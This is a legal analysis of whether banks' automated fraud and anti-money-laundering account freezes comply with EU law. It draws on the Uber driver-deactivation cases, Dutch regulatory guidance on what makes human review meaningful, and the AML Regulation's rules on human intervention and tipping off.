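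The Dutch authority has since applied Article 22 to temporary blocks for suspected fraud, although the accounts belonged to drivers. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026), a statement by the French regulator, reports that the case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam.

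The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. According to Reuters reporter Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber's systems looked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that inflated the fare or trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete. When the software flagged suspected fraud, Uber temporarily suspended the driver's account. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension and, according to the authority, to permanent removal.

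CNIL explains that the authority found the account blocks were automated decisions because no human took part in them. They affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money. The finding is relevant to banks because it covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud as well as permanent removals.

Uber replied that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivation and called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. Sterling reports that Uber deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

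Uber's defence of the fraud suspensions is similar to the one a bank would offer for a temporary block. It has two weaknesses under the 2024 advice's reading of Article 22. First, human review before a permanent ban comes too late to prevent a driver from losing income during the suspension. Second, if the test is the potential of this type of decision to harm people, the usual length of a suspension is not conclusive. A firm would have a stronger defence if its system automatically lifted every suspension after, say, an hour, because even the longest suspension would be brief.

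Uber said it would appeal the fine, and the trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports that it has done so. PPC Land also cites an analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced up to May 2026. The amount is also a poor guide to the likely fine for an automatic suspension, because it reflects Uber's worldwide turnover and covers a second infringement, Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. The authority did not divide the sum between the two infringements.

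### From drivers to bank customers

The comparison with a bank is strong on the question of whether a temporary block is a decision, because in both cases software flags possible fraud and locks someone out of an account, and a person reviews the case afterwards, if at all.

The comparison with a suspended driver is also fairly strong on significant effects, although the harm differs. The driver loses all income from the platform, while a bank customer with a frozen account still earns but cannot spend the wages or savings in it. Over a weekend, that may be worse than losing two days' fares for someone with one account and no cash, but someone with accounts at three banks may hardly notice. The effect also depends on what the bank blocks. If it freezes only the disputed €3,900, the comparison is much weaker.

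The main difference between the Uber case and a bank's block is urgency. A detour usually costs a passenger a few euros, which Uber can refund the next day, so little is lost if a person examines the evidence before suspending the driver. A bank has ten seconds to complete an instant payment and may never recover the money. The bank's block is no less automated, but the urgency gives the bank a much better case for one of the exceptions to Article 22, and the Uber fine offers little guidance on that question.

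### Exceptions for an automatic freeze

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

Consent is the least promising exception for a bank. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and the customer must be able to withdraw it at any time. Honest customers might well agree to automatic freezes, but a money mule would refuse, or would withdraw consent before the stolen money arrived. The bank could hardly run its fraud controls only on the customers who agreed to them.

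The contract exception is more useful. A bank agrees to keep its customers' money safe and to make only the payments they order, and it can plausibly argue that it cannot do either without automatic blocks. But the automation must be necessary for the contract. Under the EDPB's guidelines, it is unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work as well, though the EDPB also accepts that the volume of data can make routine human involvement impractical.

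This reasoning probably justifies automatically holding the €3,900 transfer at 10:40 p.m., because no analyst could review it in time and the customer could lose the money. The block becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts, because at some point an analyst could have reviewed it. A broader block is also harder to justify. The bank may need to block other transfers from the same phone, but it is harder to see why it must stop the customer from buying food with her card. If the bank has no analysts working at weekends, the freeze that lasts until Monday is necessary only because of its staffing.

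The exception fits a freeze on a suspected mule's account less well than one on a victim's. Freezing a victim's account protects the customer who holds the contract, whereas freezing a mule's account protects someone else, often another bank's customer. The bank could argue that no current-account contract obliges it to move stolen money, but this shows only that the contract permits the freeze, not that performing the contract requires it.

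For mule accounts, an authorising law would be a more natural basis. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives "fraud and tax-evasion monitoring and prevention" as a purpose for which EU or national law may authorise automated decisions. The recital refers to decisions that another law expressly authorises, and a recital cannot itself create an exception. Banks sometimes mistakenly treat it as the authorisation.

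EU payment law lets a bank block a card or other payment instrument on suspicion of fraud if the contract provides for this, but it does not clearly permit the bank to let software decide alone. Finland's supervisor has recommended automatic blocking, but a recommendation is not a law. Unless a court holds otherwise, a cautious bank would avoid relying on either to justify a long automated freeze.

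The authorising law must also contain suitable safeguards for the people affected. Dutch law exempts certain automated decisions by public bodies from the prohibition but leaves each body to devise its own safeguards. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers this provision invalid because safeguards must bind the organisation and cannot be left to its discretion. A law that allowed banks to freeze accounts automatically, with whatever safeguards they thought suitable, would have the same defect. The Dutch exemption would also be of little use for fraud models because it does not cover decisions based on profiling.

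A bank that relies on contract or consent for a solely automated freeze must itself allow the customer, at least, to obtain human intervention, give her side of the story, and contest the decision. Human review after the freeze can therefore be a condition of its lawfulness, even though the decision remains solely automated. A bank that makes customers wait three weeks after a freeze for a person to read their complaint would struggle to show that it provides human intervention in any useful sense.

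The customer is also entitled to know that automated decisions take place and to receive a meaningful explanation of their logic. Fraud teams, however, do not want to publish their rules. The Dutch authority accepts that a public body may give less detail before its final decision if disclosure would defeat the purpose of the check, and it notes that legislation can limit transparency further to fight fraud. But if nobody can examine a selection rule's criteria, as with the weights of a neural network, the authority considers that a public body may not use the rule, because the person affected could not challenge it effectively in court. The authority did not address private banks, many of whose models would have trouble meeting that standard.

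Payments to a clinic, a trade union or a mosque can reveal a customer's health, union membership or religion. Article 22(4) bars automated decisions based on such sensitive data unless the customer has explicitly consented or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the bank must also have suitable safeguards. The contract exception is not enough on its own. A bank that wants to freeze accounts automatically therefore has good reason to keep this information out of the model.

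### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 on 19 November 2025, in the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends data protection law. That part is separate from the regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The new article would replace people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

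This clarification could matter more to a bank than the change of structure. The weak point in the bank's contract argument is that an analyst could have reviewed the block after the first few minutes or hours. Under the Commission's text, that alone would not defeat the argument. The bank would still have to show that the freeze itself was necessary, and a customer could still demand human intervention afterwards. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have differed under the new wording. That may be true of the fraud suspensions, if Uber had relied on its contracts with drivers, but the new wording would not obviously have excused its failure to inform them.

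AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wants to abandon a general ban and make automated decisions easier. The EDPB and the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, were milder on this point. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a press release on their joint opinion, they objected most strongly to a narrower definition of personal data, but listed the new Article 22 among the changes that needed fine-tuning and asked for clarification to make it meaningful and legally sound.

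The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, then softened the proposal. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the first compromise draft in *The Digital Omnibus* (March 2026) for removing several of the changes it considered most dangerous, but still wanted legislators to reject the whole package. By May, the Council's revised Article 22 was closer to the existing one. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, explains that it kept much of the Commission's rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject" wording, and with it the prohibition that the Court of Justice had recognised in the SCHUFA case. The Council's draft moved the clarification about contracts to a recital.

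Barczentewicz, who supports the reform, considers this a loss, because a recital can influence how courts read a law but does not bind them as an article does. The May draft also tasked the EDPB with specifying criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. If that arrangement survived, the authorities that now read "necessary" strictly would have considerable influence over how much the recital helped a bank.

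The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament were to begin once the Parliament had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. That may take some time, because members of the Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's data protection and online privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). In the meantime, the existing Article 22 applies, and a bank that freezes accounts automatically has to justify each kind of freeze under the article's current exceptions.

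## What makes a human review meaningful

A bank can avoid depending on the exceptions to Article 22 by having a person decide on each freeze before it takes effect, but only if that person's involvement is real. Under the EDPB's guidelines on automated decisions, a firm "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Under the same guidelines, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

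Human review is clearly a token gesture when an employee clicks "approve" on every alert, but it may also be one when the employee reads every alert carefully and lacks the information or permission to disagree.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues, relying on the SCHUFA judgment, that a decision can still be solely automated under the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have followed the AI Act's rules on human oversight and warned the reviewers about automation bias. Those rules concern how the two firms set up the oversight, but whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how the decision was actually made.

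The EDPB's guidelines do not specify how much time, information or freedom a reviewer needs. On 23 July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on this question. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), lists four areas: people, technology and design, process, and governance. Its March 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), explains the same four through examples and questions. The draft covers every sector, from job applications to benefits, so a bank has to work out how each area applies to an account freeze.

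### Information and competence

On the first point, the authority is mainly concerned with whether the reviewer can consider facts that the model did not. If she cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. Two of the draft's examples apply easily to banks. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the customer has a protected address. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final guidance still requires reviewers to look beyond the model's inputs.

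For the €3,900 transfer at 10:40 p.m., the reviewer would therefore need more than the payment data behind the score. The customer may have told the bank last week that she had a new phone. If that note is in a system the fraud team cannot open, the reviewer is repeating the model's work with less data. The reviewer should also be able to phone the customer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that extra enquiries can burden people and that special restrictions apply to sensitive data, so doubt about a phone would not justify reading someone's payments to a clinic.

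The reviewer must also understand roughly how the model reaches its results and how often it is wrong. One test in the draft is whether she could make the decision without the model. If one person can't be an expert in both the investigation and the software, the authority suggests using a team.

The firm's own interests can also keep a review from being meaningful. The draft gives the example of an insurance intermediary that instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A bank that judges its reviewers only on fraud losses would put similar pressure on them, because missed frauds would count against them but wrongly frozen accounts would not.

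### The reviewer's screen

The second heading, technology and design, covers how the software can influence the person checking it. Before the reviewer has read anything else, a red risk score or the label "potential fraudster" may suggest that the customer has committed fraud. Experiments on reviewers support this concern. A bare number such as 0.5 is little help if the reviewer cannot tell how it compares with other scores.

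A reviewer deciding on a freeze should see which features of the payment or account led to the alert, described in neutral terms. She should be able to correct wrong data and request what is missing. Showing her more data does not always help, because a model may use thousands of data points and nobody can weigh them all.

Whether a review is meaningful also depends on the options the reviewer has. In the authority's view, a decision becomes more automated the more the person has to adapt to the algorithm, for example when it allows only yes or no where staff could once find a tailored solution. A bank's reviewer is in this position if she can only freeze the whole account or dismiss the alert. She may think it would be better to hold the €3,900 and leave the customer's card working, but the system doesn't let her do that.

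### Timing, workload and authority

The third category is process, which includes most of what a bank would have to pay for. On timing, the authority considers review less meaningful when a person only checks a finished output. A thorough analysis at that point can still be enough if it comes before the final decision, here the freeze, and can change it.

The draft sets no minimum time per case because the time needed depends on the context, and decisions with milder consequences may need less. The authority treats daily quotas as a possible obstacle to meaningful review. Even without a minimum, comparing alert volume with staffing can show that a claimed review is implausible. The invented bank with the stricter threshold raises about 1,600 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 267 hours, a full day's work for about 36 analysts. If the bank employs six, each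 alert gets an average of 1.7 minutes, including opening the file.

Authority means that the reviewer may reject the model's output and does so when necessary. Formal permission may not be enough. When the Polish public employment service introduced a profiling algorithm, a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, citing research on the service, reports that staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors. Reviewers also need to know how to make a change. In another of the regulator's examples, a manager sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown him how to correct it in the system.

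A bank's reviewer should be able to refuse a freeze herself, with the tools she has, during the shift in which the alert arrives. The bank may check and correct her work, but it should not punish her when a payment she released on reasonable grounds turns out to be fraudulent, because her safest choice would then always be to freeze the account.

### Responsibility for the review

The fourth heading, governance, is meant to keep responsibility with the organisation. Without it, the reviewer can be blamed for a bad model or an impossible workload. The authority recommends written procedures, tests with reviewers before the system goes live, and continued monitoring afterwards. The bank should also record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

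Training reviewers also helps make their review meaningful. The draft cites an Austrian court ruling that a controller, the organisation responsible for the processing, must train and instruct its reviewers not to accept the algorithm's results uncritically.

The authority considers the same factors relevant when a customer exercises her right to human intervention after a lawful automated freeze. Intervention by a complaints handler who can only repeat the model's result to her is no more meaningful than review by someone who could only approve that result.

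### Uber's risk team in two courts

A company can have much of this on paper and still not convince a court, as Uber found in a dispute with four drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that people had made those decisions, whereas CNIL reports that there was no human intervention in the case behind the 2026 fine.

De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* describes a ruling of 11 March 2021 on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts. Uber told the court that its software only signalled possible fraud. It said that a specialised team then investigated the facts, using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. Based on this explanation, the court accepted that there had been meaningful human intervention and rejected the drivers' claim.

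The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different result on 4 April 2023, although Uber described much the same process. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* gives the fullest account. Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of the operational risk team took the final step. The protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's output. The court nevertheless found that, for three of the four drivers, the deactivation was based exclusively on automated processing. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and there was no evidence that it had contacted these drivers or let them give their side.

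The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and this was not disputed, which made it plausible enough that a human had really intervened. All four cases involved the same company, software and protocols, but his differed because Uber could point to a specific event, the interview.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked from Kraków and, according to Uber, investigated every fraud signal manually. Uber did not show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". There were also no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and whose cases it had then decided on the basis of the conversation. (The same summary ends by reporting that all the cases involved meaningful intervention, which contradicts its own account of the reasoning. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*,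 and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* both report that Uber lost.)

Eurofound says the court found that the reviews were only symbolic. That goes a little further than the reasoning in the fuller accounts, in which Uber failed to show that the reviews were more than symbolic. The employees in Kraków may have investigated every case carefully, in which case Uber lost because it could not prove that they had.

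### Who has to prove the review

The two rulings also reflect different expectations about evidence. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that, after the 2021 judgments, the drivers' organisations complained that the court had put the burden on drivers to show that they had been subject to automated decisions. This is hard for drivers to show, because they have little way of knowing how their cases were handled in another country.

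Dutch civil procedure normally requires whoever asserts a fact to prove it, but Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR require the controller to be able to demonstrate its compliance. *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie*, a lecture by Leiden law professor Zwenne (2024), quotes a March 2023 Amsterdam ruling against Facebook that treats this as a departure from the normal rule. The court required Facebook, as the controller, to prove that its processing was lawful, and noted that the relevant facts lay mainly within Facebook's own domain.

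It is less certain that the appeal court applied the same principle to Uber. An earlier lecture, Zwenneblog (2023), raises a partial reversal of the burden of proof only as a question. A bank would still be unwise to assume that the customer will have to prove that nobody read her file.

The Dutch data protection authority raised the same problem with the tax administration, the Belastingdienst, over its selection tools. In its response, the Belastingdienst lists the concern that review after a selection was not always meaningful, or that the agency had not yet been able to show that it was. The authority asked for improvement without having to establish which was true.

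If a court finds that the human review was not meaningful, the company may also have to explain its decision. The appeal court held that the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic covers only solely automated decisions (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). The decisions about three of the drivers fell into that category, so Uber had to tell them which factors it had considered and, in general terms, how it had weighed them. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply in two drivers' cases, and the penalties came to €584,000 (ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

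Metikoš criticises the narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The Austrian regulator had ordered disclosure in such a case. Under the Dutch court's reading, a bank that proves its review was genuine may owe the customer less explanation of the model, so it has another reason to keep good records.

### Records of a genuine review

Neither court set out a list of required documents. But the gaps in Uber's evidence, together with the Dutch guidance, suggest what a firm in its position should be able to produce:

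- a log for each case, with the reviewer's name, the time she opened and closed it, and the documents she consulted;
- her reasons in her own words, including at least one fact that did not come from the model, where there was one;
- where two people must agree, each person's verdict, recorded before either saw the other's;
- notes of any contact with the customer, and whether it changed the outcome;
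- the number of alerts that reviewers rejected, and how often two reviewers disagreed;
- the protocol and training material in force at the time, including the reviewer's power to refuse.

The reviewer's written reasons are probably the most valuable part of the record. A note such as "The customer confirmed by phone that she did not order the transfer" is evidence that someone investigated, whereas "Score 0.97, fraud confirmed" only repeats the alert. A firm can fake such notes with templates, but this is fairly easy to detect because the same sentence will appear in hundreds of files.

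Contact with the person affected was decisive in the case of Uber's fourth driver, but it will not suit every freeze. Phoning the victim of a hacked account is sensible and may settle the matter quickly. Phoning a suspected money mule may prompt him to empty the account, and laws against tipping off may restrict what the bank can tell him. To show that its review of a mule account was meaningful, the bank will have to rely more on the analyst's reasons and on evidence that she sometimes refuses to freeze an account.

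### Three reviewers

Suppose three banks each require an employee to approve a freeze before it takes effect. All three could truthfully say that they freeze no account without a human decision.

The first bank's reviewer sees only the customer's name and a score of 0.93. She has the authority and time to refuse the freeze, but any refusal would be a guess because she has no other information. Her approval therefore adds nothing to the score, and her review is a token gesture under almost any reading of the guidelines. A list of the factors behind the score would help her understand the alert, but she would still need independent information to check whether it was right.

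The second reviewer has the whole file and full authority, but only 30 seconds. That may be enough for some alerts, and she can dismiss one in ten seconds if the "unknown payee" is the customer's own savings account. But she can't read months of payments or reach the customer by phone in that time, so a 30-second limit on every case would probably fail. The draft refers to research on content moderators who had a few seconds per item, and their presence suggested human control when there was very little.

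Whether the review is meaningful depends largely on what happens when the reviewer's 30 seconds run out. If she can pass a difficult case to a colleague while the account stays open, her review is a first screening and the colleague makes the real decision. If the account freezes unless she objects in time, the model's output determines the outcome of every case she could not finish.

The third reviewer is the hardest to judge. She has the file and enough time, and she can freeze an account alone, but she needs a manager's consent to overrule the model and release one. Uber's rule, at least as written, did the opposite. Two people had to agree to deactivate a driver, so either could prevent it.

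This reviewer lacks the authority to change the outcome on her own. The bank could argue that she and the manager decide together, and the Dutch authority does accept review by a team. This argument works if the manager is available when the alert arrives, reads her reasons and usually agrees when they are good. It fails if he treats her requests as a waste of his time, because she will soon stop making them. The bank would need to show how many requests she made, how many he granted and how long each took. A year without refusals would be a bad sign if she had made no requests.

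### Whether anyone can audit the standard

A fair objection is that all this is too vague to audit. There is no threshold for "meaningful", and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concedes in the draft that nobody has yet fully defined the term. The regulator describes the draft as a tool rather than a checklist and says the circumstances of each case are decisive. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether the third reviewer's review was meaningful.

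The consultation did not resolve the problem. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) proposed that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable", which is sensible, but an auditor would still have to interpret each of the four adjectives. Other respondents asked what legal status the guidance would have and described some algorithms as virtually impossible to follow, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

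The authority suggests testing whether the review works in practice. A firm can monitor the override rate, which is the share of alerts on which reviewers reject the model's suggestion. It can plant misleading data or wrong outputs among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. It can also give reviewers some cases without the model's output and track complaints and objections from the people affected.

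Reviewers may reject few alerts because they are careless or because the model is accurate, so an override rate is informative only alongside an estimate of how often the model is wrong. At the invented bank's stricter threshold, about 1,000 of the 1,600 daily alerts concern honest customers. If reviewers reject 2% of the alerts, or 32, then even if every rejection is correct, 968 honest customers still have their accounts frozen that day. An auditor could see that this review has failed without a definition of "meaningful". The bank can estimate the model's error rate by having a separate team investigate a random sample of alerts in depth.

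This partly answers the objection by giving auditors something to measure and making the worst reviews easy to identify, but the draft sets no threshold for judging the cases in between. The measures also have side effects. A target for rejections would encourage reviewers to release accounts at random, and the authority itself warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm.

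Statistics are also of limited use in a particular customer's case, because a team that catches 95% of planted errors may still have approved her freeze without opening the file. In the Uber appeal, the company had neither general figures nor evidence about the three individual drivers. A bank with only general figures could satisfy an auditor but still lose a case brought by the customer.

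## Human review in anti-money-laundering and payment law

Under the GDPR, a bank can either have a person decide on each freeze or freeze accounts automatically under one of the exceptions to Article 22. Anti-money-laundering law will remove that choice for certain decisions about customers. It also requires banks to stop suspicious payments and keep their suspicions from the customer, which makes careful review harder. Payment law limits how long a bank can hold a payment for human review.

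### Article 76(5) clause by clause

The European Union's rule on human review is in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), usually called the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation. The regulation binds banks, payment firms and the other businesses that must watch for criminal money. Most of its requirements apply from 10 July 2027, according to *EU AMLR*, a guide by the compliance vendor Shufti. Article 76(5) allows these firms to make decisions resulting from automated processes, including profiling and AI, if they meet three conditions.

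Clause (a) limits the system to data the firm obtained under Chapter III of the regulation, which covers customer due diligence. Under that chapter, a bank establishes who the customer is, what she wants the account for and, where necessary, where her money comes from. The chapter also covers ongoing monitoring, so her transactions should count too, but a marketing profile from a data broker would not.

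It is less certain whether device data counts as due diligence data. In June 2026 the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, published draft guidelines on monitoring. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, objects that the draft includes IP addresses and device location among the triggers that should lead a firm to review a customer again. The group argues that people have good reasons to log in from cafés and use VPNs. If AMLA keeps these triggers, a bank could say it collects such data as part of due diligence.

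Warnings from other banks seem to fall outside clause (a), because banks exchange them under Chapter VI, on information-sharing partnerships. If so, an analyst could use them but an automated decision could not. Under Article 75, a bank must assess a partner's information before basing a decision that affects a customer relationship on it. Partners may share AI-generated information only if the process that produced it had adequate human oversight. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes a similar rule for fraud data in the coming Payment Services Regulation.

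Clause (b) requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision:

- to enter into a business relationship, or to refuse to enter into or maintain one;
- to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction;
- to increase or decrease the due diligence that the firm applies to a customer.

The clause requires "meaningful" human intervention to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. It does not define "meaningful", so the tests that data protection authorities apply under Article 22 are the obvious guide. It also does not specify when the person must intervene, but its stated aim points to review before the bank closes the account, because a reviewer who first sees the file afterwards can only correct a bad decision.

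For the decisions it lists, clause (b) is stricter than the GDPR. A bank that closes accounts automatically can try to justify this under Article 22 as necessary for its contracts, but clause (b) has no such exception. Clause (b) may also protect more customers, because it refers simply to a "customer" and so could cover a limited company, which cannot rely on Article 22. A bank might argue that companies are excluded because Article 76 is about personal data, but this argument is weak if the bank's model has processed data about the company's directors and owners, as it usually will have.

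Under clause (c), the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion to the financial intelligence unit. How much of this right remains after a freeze depends on the secrecy rules.

### Whether a temporary freeze needs a person

Clause (b) requires a person to be involved when a firm refuses an occasional transaction. AMLA uses that term for a transaction outside any business relationship, such as a €3,900 cash transfer for a walk-in customer. The clause does not require a person to be involved when a bank refuses an ordinary payment of the same amount from a customer's account, and it does not mention freezes.

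On a narrow reading, the list in Article 76 is complete and does not include a temporary freeze, because the customer still has her account and her contract and the bank has not refused to maintain either. The wording of Article 75 supports this reading. Its rule on shared information covers decisions that "have an impact on the business relationship", which plainly include a freeze. The legislators could have used the same phrase in Article 76 but chose a more specific list.

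On a broader reading, a freeze counts as a decision not to maintain the relationship, because the customer can no longer pay from the account. Otherwise, a bank could avoid clause (b) by freezing accounts indefinitely instead of closing them. The list also includes milder decisions than a freeze. If a person must be involved before a bank asks a customer for more documents, it would be odd to let software alone block the customer's access to their money.

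The narrow reading seems better for a block of a day or two, and the broader one for an indefinite freeze on the whole account. The text does not define when a short block becomes an indefinite freeze. A cautious bank would set a deadline for a person to decide whether the freeze continues.

Many anti-money-laundering freezes will involve a listed decision anyway. If a bank freezes an account until the customer proves where a deposit came from, it has usually also increased its due diligence on her, and clause (b) requires a person for that step.

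AMLA's draft guidelines are consistent with the narrow reading but do not settle the question. *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that a firm that cannot get up-to-date information from a customer may temporarily suspend or restrict her transactions before it ends the relationship. This treats suspension and termination as separate steps, but it concerns missing information, not a freeze that follows an alert.

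A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026) reports that, in the draft, AMLA expects effective human oversight where appropriate. Privacy First complains that the draft does not say human intervention must be meaningful. It would prefer a ban on automated risk profiling, partly because it doubts that a person can judge from a system's output whether someone is a criminal. AMLA (2026) took comments until 3 September, and CMS expects the final guidelines before the end of the year.

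The narrow reading could also help banks justify automatic freezes. Under the opening words of Article 76(5), firms "may adopt decisions resulting from automated processes". If a freeze is such a decision but is not on the list in clause (b), a bank could argue that the article authorises automatic freezes, subject only to clauses (a) and (c). Article 22 of the GDPR accepts authorisation by EU law, and banks most need it for suspected mules' accounts, because the contract exception fits badly there.

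The argument is plausible but risky. An authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, and a customer can hardly challenge a decision if the bank cannot reveal the reason for it. Article 76(4) also limits the processing to preventing money laundering and terrorist financing, so at best the authorisation would cover the mule's bank. The victim's bank, which stops the €3,900 to protect its own customer from a thief, would need another legal ground.

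### From alert to suspicion

Other articles of the regulation give banks reason to act quickly. Article 69 requires a bank to report promptly to the financial intelligence unit when it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that money comes from crime, whatever the amount. Under Article 71, a bank must not carry out a transaction that it knows or suspects to be related to criminal proceeds until it has submitted a report and followed any instructions from the authorities. If it receives no contrary instruction within three working days of the report, it may go ahead after assessing the risks. A payment reported on a Friday could therefore wait until the following Wednesday.

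Whether a person can review a case before the bank must act depends on when the bank begins to "suspect". Article 69(2) requires the bank to assess a transaction against any relevant fact it knows, including the customer's profile and the origin and destination of the money. This suggests that an alert is a reason to make that assessment, and that suspicion is one possible result. If every alert were a suspicion, the bank would have to stop and report each flagged transaction before anyone had read the file. At the invented bank's looser threshold, that would mean about 10,800 reports a day, most of them about honest customers.

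AMLA's draft, as CMS summarises it, follows the same order. Firms should assess alerts without undue delay, take the riskiest first and escalate those that need more analysis. Software may close an alert by itself only if the automated analysis found no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk indicator.

A bank cannot use this order to postpone a suspicion indefinitely. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" is an objective test, so a bank that leaves a strong alert unread for three weeks may be in breach of its duty to report. Article 71 words the duty to stop the transaction more narrowly, referring only to what the bank knows or suspects, so an unread alert might not trigger it. Few compliance officers, however, would want to argue this to a supervisor.

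Stopping a transaction also differs from freezing an account. If a mule receives the stolen €3,900 and orders a transfer abroad, Article 71 requires his bank to hold the transfer once it suspects the money is stolen. The article does not require the bank to block his wages or grocery payments. However, if the suspect money makes up most of the balance, the bank may feel obliged to refuse every payment, which amounts to a freeze.

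Article 71(2) lets a payment go ahead if the bank cannot refrain from making it, or if refraining would frustrate efforts to pursue the suspects, for example by warning them. The bank must inform the financial intelligence unit immediately afterwards. Anti-money-laundering law therefore does not always require immediate blocking, and a reviewer may have good reason to leave an account open.

The regulation gives a bank more protection when it mistakenly reports a customer than when it mistakenly freezes an account. Under Article 72, a bank or employee who reports in good faith incurs no liability, even if no crime took place. This protection covers disclosure to the authorities but not the harm a freeze does to the customer. An analyst who is unsure can therefore report at little legal risk to the bank, but she should decide separately whether to freeze the account.

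### What a reviewer may ask and a customer may hear

Article 73 bans tipping off. Bank staff must not tell a customer that they are assessing her transactions for suspicion, that they are sending or have sent a report, or that a money-laundering analysis is under way or may follow. The ban therefore applies before any report exists, including to an analyst who has just opened a money-laundering alert.

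This restricts an analyst's ability to hear the customer's side, the part of a review that courts and regulators value most. The three drivers won their appeal against Uber partly because nothing showed that the company had heard their side. An analyst can ask a suspected mule questions a bank might ask any customer, such as who sent the money, what it was for and whether there is an invoice, but cannot tell him that another bank's customer says she was robbed and ask him to respond.

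Questions that conceal the bank's suspicion get poorer answers. Suppose a student sold a laptop to a stranger, who paid with stolen money. Asked what the payment was for, the student may reply only "a sale", whereas he would send the advert, the messages and the courier's receipt if he knew what the bank suspected. Even a routine question can reveal the suspicion if it arrives an hour after an unusual payment.

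Article 73(5) allows two banks involved in the same transaction to share this information, provided that both are bound by professional secrecy and data protection rules. The analyst at the student's bank can therefore ask the sending bank whether its customer has reported a fraud and what she said about it. A reviewer who cannot speak freely to the account holder should probably ask before freezing anything.

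The victim's bank has an easier task because its customer is not the person under suspicion. Its analyst can phone her, ask whether she ordered the €3,900 transfer and warn her about a thief, but still must not mention any report about the payee.

A similar difference affects what the bank can tell a customer after a freeze. It can tell a fraud victim what happened and what to do next. It can tell a suspected mule that it has restricted his account, and perhaps which documents it needs, but it cannot tell him that it suspects money laundering. The wrongly suspected student gets the same uninformative message as a guilty customer, and has less idea why his account was restricted.

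The right to an explanation in clause (c) does not solve this. Its exception covers the report, so a customer could argue that the bank must still explain why it closed his account, but an honest explanation would often reveal the assessment that led to the report. British firms face a related problem when a customer asks for the data they hold on him. A&O Shearman's *UK JMLSG Final Amendments To Part 1 of AML/CFT Guidance* notes that the industry's guidance group has revised its advice on such requests where a firm has filed a suspicion report.

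Privacy First criticises the section on suspensions in AMLA's draft for ignoring the customer's position. It wants firms to request only relevant information, explain why they need it, allow enough time for a reply, and phone the customer if the written answer is not good enough. It also wants the member of staff to know the customer's line of business. A bank could do nearly all of this while it updates its records. An analyst assessing a suspicion could still allow time and make the call, but could only partly explain why the bank needs the information.

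### How long a payment can wait

The ten-second deadline for instant euro payments leaves no time for a person to act first. For an ordinary credit transfer, EU law generally gives the bank until the end of the next business day. If the customer had chosen an ordinary transfer, an analyst could have reviewed the €3,900 payment the next morning without making it late.

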